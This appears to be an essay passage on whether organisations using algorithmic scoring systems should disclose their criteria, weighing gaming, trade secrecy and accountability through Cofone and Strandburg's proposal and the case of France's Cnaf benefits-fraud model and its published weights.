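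Accurate factors are usually hard to game. A charity looking for committed staff could favour applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, and hardly anyone would do that just to impress an employer. If it favoured applicants who had volunteered ten hours in total, many people could put in the time, but so little volunteering would be poor evidence of commitment even if nobody were gaming the criterion.

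The exceptions are factors that are accurate by coincidence. If only gang members use a certain building, the police can identify members by watching the door, until the gang finds out and moves. Fraud investigators may rely on similar clues, and fraudsters have strong reasons to adapt. The gaming argument is therefore more convincing for fraud detection than for lending, where a good repayment record takes years to build.

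Secrecy doesn't always prevent gaming. Cofone and Strandburg cite research by Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues on Uber drivers, who organised in online communities to game the company's software while Uber kept closing the loopholes. Secrecy is probably better at stopping a lone applicant than a group that can compare results, so an agency worried about organised fraud has less reason to rely on it.

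### How disclosure can make a model more accurate

Disclosure may even improve predictions. In a *Management Science* paper that Cofone and Strandburg cite, Qiaochu Wang and colleagues found that making a machine-learning model transparent can increase its predictive power even when people game it and gaming takes little effort.

A lender has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay. It has noticed that people who buy felt pads to protect their floors are more likely to repay.

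1. While the rule is secret, 35 of the reliable applicants and 15 of the unreliable ones happen to have bought pads. The lender approves everyone with pads and gets 70 of the 100 decisions right.
2. The lender could also check whether people save a fixed sum every month, which reliable people find easier. But few applicants of either kind do this, because they don't know that it counts, so the factor adds little.
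3. The lender publishes its rules. Everyone buys felt pads, and the pads no longer distinguish anyone.
4. The lender drops the pads and announces that it will count six months of regular saving instead.
5. Now 45 of the reliable applicants save regularly, but only five of the unreliable ones manage it. The lender gets 90 decisions right.

Gaming made a weak factor useless, but disclosure made a better one useful by giving reliable applicants a reason to save. This works only because saving is harder for unreliable applicants. If it were equally easy for everyone, both factors would be worthless and the lender would be right half the time. Reliable applicants also now have to save for six months to get a loan that most of them would have got under the secret rule. A lender therefore can't assume that disclosure will make its model either less or more accurate.

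### What would a competitor learn?

Trade secrecy normally has limits, because a rival may take a product apart to see how it works or invent the same thing independently. For most industrial inventions, this takes roughly as long as the inventor needs to recover the investment.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that these limits often fail for decision systems. A lender uses its model in private, and the results are scattered among thousands of applicants, so a rival has nothing to reverse-engineer. The rival also lacks the lender's records of who repaid, which the lender may have collected cheaply in the course of business. The secret can therefore last much longer than the lender's investment justifies.

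Copying is still a real danger, because a rival that obtained a points table could use it immediately without the records used to build it. How much this would hurt the owner depends on whether its advantage lies in the formula or in the data. SCHUFA evidently thought it could publish its new score's points and stay in business, but a small company whose only asset is its formula might not survive doing the same.

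A government body that builds its own model has a poor case for trade secrecy, because the public has already paid for the model and no competitor can take away the body's customers. If the body commissions a model from a company, the price can cover the cost of development. A company has a better case for secrecy if it sells the same ready-made product to many customers.

Secrecy also encourages useful innovation only if buyers can tell good models from bad ones. An employer that buys hiring software may never find out how many good candidates it rejected. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Without some disclosure, a bad model may be as profitable as a good one. Companies can sometimes rely on patents or copyright instead of secrecy. Since the ruling in C-203/22, companies in the EU can no longer withhold information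 just by calling it a trade secret.

### Whose interests does secrecy serve?

An organisation may also want secrecy because its model is bad. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts for other people but has different interests and knows things they don't. They treat government bodies as agents of the public, along with companies that decide on jobs, housing, education and credit, because the law already requires these companies to serve public aims such as avoiding discrimination. They claim this of companies only "for certain purposes", so a bank isn't the public's agent in everything it does.

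An agent may spend too little on accuracy if nobody can see the mistakes, or may prevent only the mistakes that others will blame it for. One example is PredPol, a program that predicts crimes. Between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were reportedly false alarms, depending on the type of crime. Police departments would complain if it missed a crime, but the people it wrongly flagged had no say. An organisation in this position has good reason to exaggerate the risks of gaming and copying.

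To find such problems, Cofone and Strandburg would first require organisations to publish how often they wrongly approve and wrongly refuse people in each social group. If a model makes many errors of both kinds, they see almost no case for secrecy, because gaming could do little further harm to its accuracy and it contains little innovation for rivals to copy. If a model makes few errors for any group, people can rarely game it, but its owner has the strongest claim to trade secrecy. In the harder cases between these two, an unexplained difference between groups, or between the two kinds of error, would oblige the organisation to justify itself and perhaps to disclose more.

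This trigger would go off very often. For example, a lender might sort people into a low-risk class, in which 20% default, and a high-risk class, in which 60% default, and refuse everyone in the high-risk class. Within each class, groups A and B default at the same rate, but 20% of group A is high-risk, compared with 50% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, out of 100 | 72 | 60 |
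| Would repay but refused | 8 | 20 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 11% | 33% |

The lender treats equally risky people alike, yet it refuses good borrowers in group B three times as often. That disparity deserves an explanation, and better data might help the lender identify more of those good borrowers. But it doesn't prove that the lender designed the model carelessly or wants to hide something. The trigger is sensible as a reason to ask questions, provided that regulators are prepared to accept some of the lenders' explanations.

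Ordinary lending records can't supply these figures because they show no outcome for refused applicants. Cofone and Strandburg reply that organisations can estimate error rates from test data, and that failing to produce any estimate is a warning sign. When the true outcomes are unknown, the two suggest comparing approval rates across groups instead. This is practical, but approval rates can differ for good or bad reasons, so they are much weaker evidence than error rates.

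### Different information for different audiences

After an organisation publishes its error rates, regulators still have to decide what else it should disclose and to whom. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish disclosures that carry little risk from those that need tailoring, and would let some readers see more than others.

| Type of disclosure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Low-risk | Error rates, including by group; results by group; how well training and test data represent the population |
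| Tailored | A general description of the method; data sources; code without its sensitive parts; intended uses and plans for monitoring |
| For restricted audiences | Details that people could game or rivals could copy |

Restricted audiences include independent auditors, expert agencies, and courts that order the parties to keep what they see confidential. Unions or public interest groups could also examine a model on behalf of the people it affects. Disclosure could happen in phases, with auditors seeing the weights only if the error rates look suspicious.

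The proposal almost reverses the priorities of Koops and Leenes. Facts about training data would be among the first things disclosed, and weights may be the last. In one example, a company publishes the code of its hiring system but removes the weights. Training data are safe to describe partly because applicants can't change them, but for the same reason the description rarely helps an applicant. Information that an applicant could use to improve her result is more likely to be withheld, because someone else could use it to cheat.

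Cofone and Strandburg reduce this conflict by applying their four conditions for gaming to each item of information separately, and few factors meet all four. They also want people to be able to improve their qualifications and correct mistakes. But because the scheme starts from error rates, if an accurate model wrongly refuses a woman, its accuracy could weaken her claim to see more.

Restricted audiences also recreate the original problem, since an auditor paid by the bank may not want to upset it and a regulator may become too close to the industry. Cofone and Strandburg admit this and suggest paying attention to how auditors are funded and perhaps giving group representatives a legal duty of loyalty. They regard public disclosure as the "gold standard" and restricted audiences as a way to handle details that publication would endanger. This order of preference is reasonable, although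 most of the restricted audiences they propose would not help a refused applicant with her own case.

### The French benefits agency that published its weights

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, is a good test of these arguments because it kept its criteria secret for years and then published them. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Each month, software scores households by how likely they are to have been overpaid, and staff use the scores to choose some of the people they investigate.

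In November 2023, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published a report on the score. The member of parliament Catherine Couturier explained in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF* that the software adds up coefficients ranging from −0.81 to +0.89 and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1. Cnaf uses logistic regression, so a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds of the predicted outcome by about 2.4, and one of −0.81 cuts them by more than half.

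The campaigners objected that the score penalised people for being poor, unemployed or disabled. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income or disability benefits all raised a person's score. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop Cnaf from using the system. By January 2026, ten more had joined them, and France's human rights ombudsman had sent the court an opinion that the campaigners say confirmed the discrimination.

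Cnaf had refused to release the code it was using, but on 15 January 2026 it published the code and weights of a new model. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), one of the campaigners' court filings, reports that five days later Cnaf was still defending secrecy about its code in court and did not mention the publication. The written stage of the case was due to close that month, and the campaigners expected a hearing in the spring.

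Cnaf uses the new model to find households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. Its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), lists 17 factors for periods before France introduced pre-filled income declarations in March 2025 and 11 for periods since. They include income, work status, benefit amounts and having a child over 19. Cnaf excluded nationality, gender, address and how often people log in to their accounts from the model. It says it chose logistic regression because people can see the effect of each factor, so the model's complexity was not an obstacle to disclosure.

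The gaming argument is weak for most of these 11 factors. Few people would take a job or ask a child to leave home to lower their score. Claimants could lie about their income or work, but Cnaf told the court that its criteria are facts it needs to calculate benefits. A claimant who overstated her income to look safer could therefore lose money. An organised fraudster might still use the list to design false claims that look low-risk.

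Claimants can easily control one factor. They can correct the income figures on their pre-filled declarations, and downward corrections raise their risk scores. According to minutes of its ethics committee, Cnaf (2025) calculated that lowering the figures by €150 in each of at least two quarterly declarations multiplies a household's risk of being targeted by 2.9. It also found that such corrections were rare and usually wrong. Publishing this factor might persuade a dishonest claimant to leave the correct figure alone, which would save Cnaf money. It might also frighten an honest claimant out of correcting a figure that was too high, and she would then receive too little. Cnaf could reduce that harm by telling people that they will not lose their benefits for making a justified correction.

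The published weights also gave the campaigners a more precise legal argument that some factors related to legally protected characteristics raise the score. They could not have shown this from a list of factors alone. Cnaf replies that it needs these facts to calculate people's benefits. The campaigners answer that using a fact to calculate a benefit is different from using it to choose whom to investigate, and they seem right.

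Their evidence on results came from a study by Cnaf's own statisticians, who had compared the 5% of recipients with the highest scores in 2024 with all recipients, under both the old model and the new one. People on minimum income, housing benefit and benefits for disabled children, among others, were over-represented in the top group under both models. La Quadrature du Net obtained the study and gave it to the court, where Cnaf called its own figures unreliable.

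Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, results like these would require Cnaf to justify the model. They don't settle whether the model is unfair, because people whose benefits depend on changing incomes may really be overpaid more often. To find out, the court would need to know how often investigations in each group found an overpayment, and the press kit doesn't include those figures. According to the press kit, the score accounts for less than 1% of all checks, but most checks are automatic. Of the 2.5 million checks that staff carried out in 2024, the score accounted for 6.5%, or about 160,000.

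Checking people at random would remove the gaming problem. According to minutes from Cnaf (2025), a working group of its ethics committee heard in November 2025 that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. Random checks would probably find fewer overpayments per investigation, but Cnaf could use them for some of its checks. They would also show whether fraudsters had learned to avoid the published criteria.

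The fraud figures can't show this yet. Cnaf detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but both years came before it published the weights. A fall in 2026 would be hard to interpret because Cnaf changed the model at the same time.

Until January 2026, Cnaf used its previous model, from 2018, to select people for investigation. La Quadrature du Net asked for that model on 28 January and had received no answer by its next court filing. The gaming argument is much weaker for a model no longer in use, and the people Cnaf investigated still have reason to ask what counted against them.
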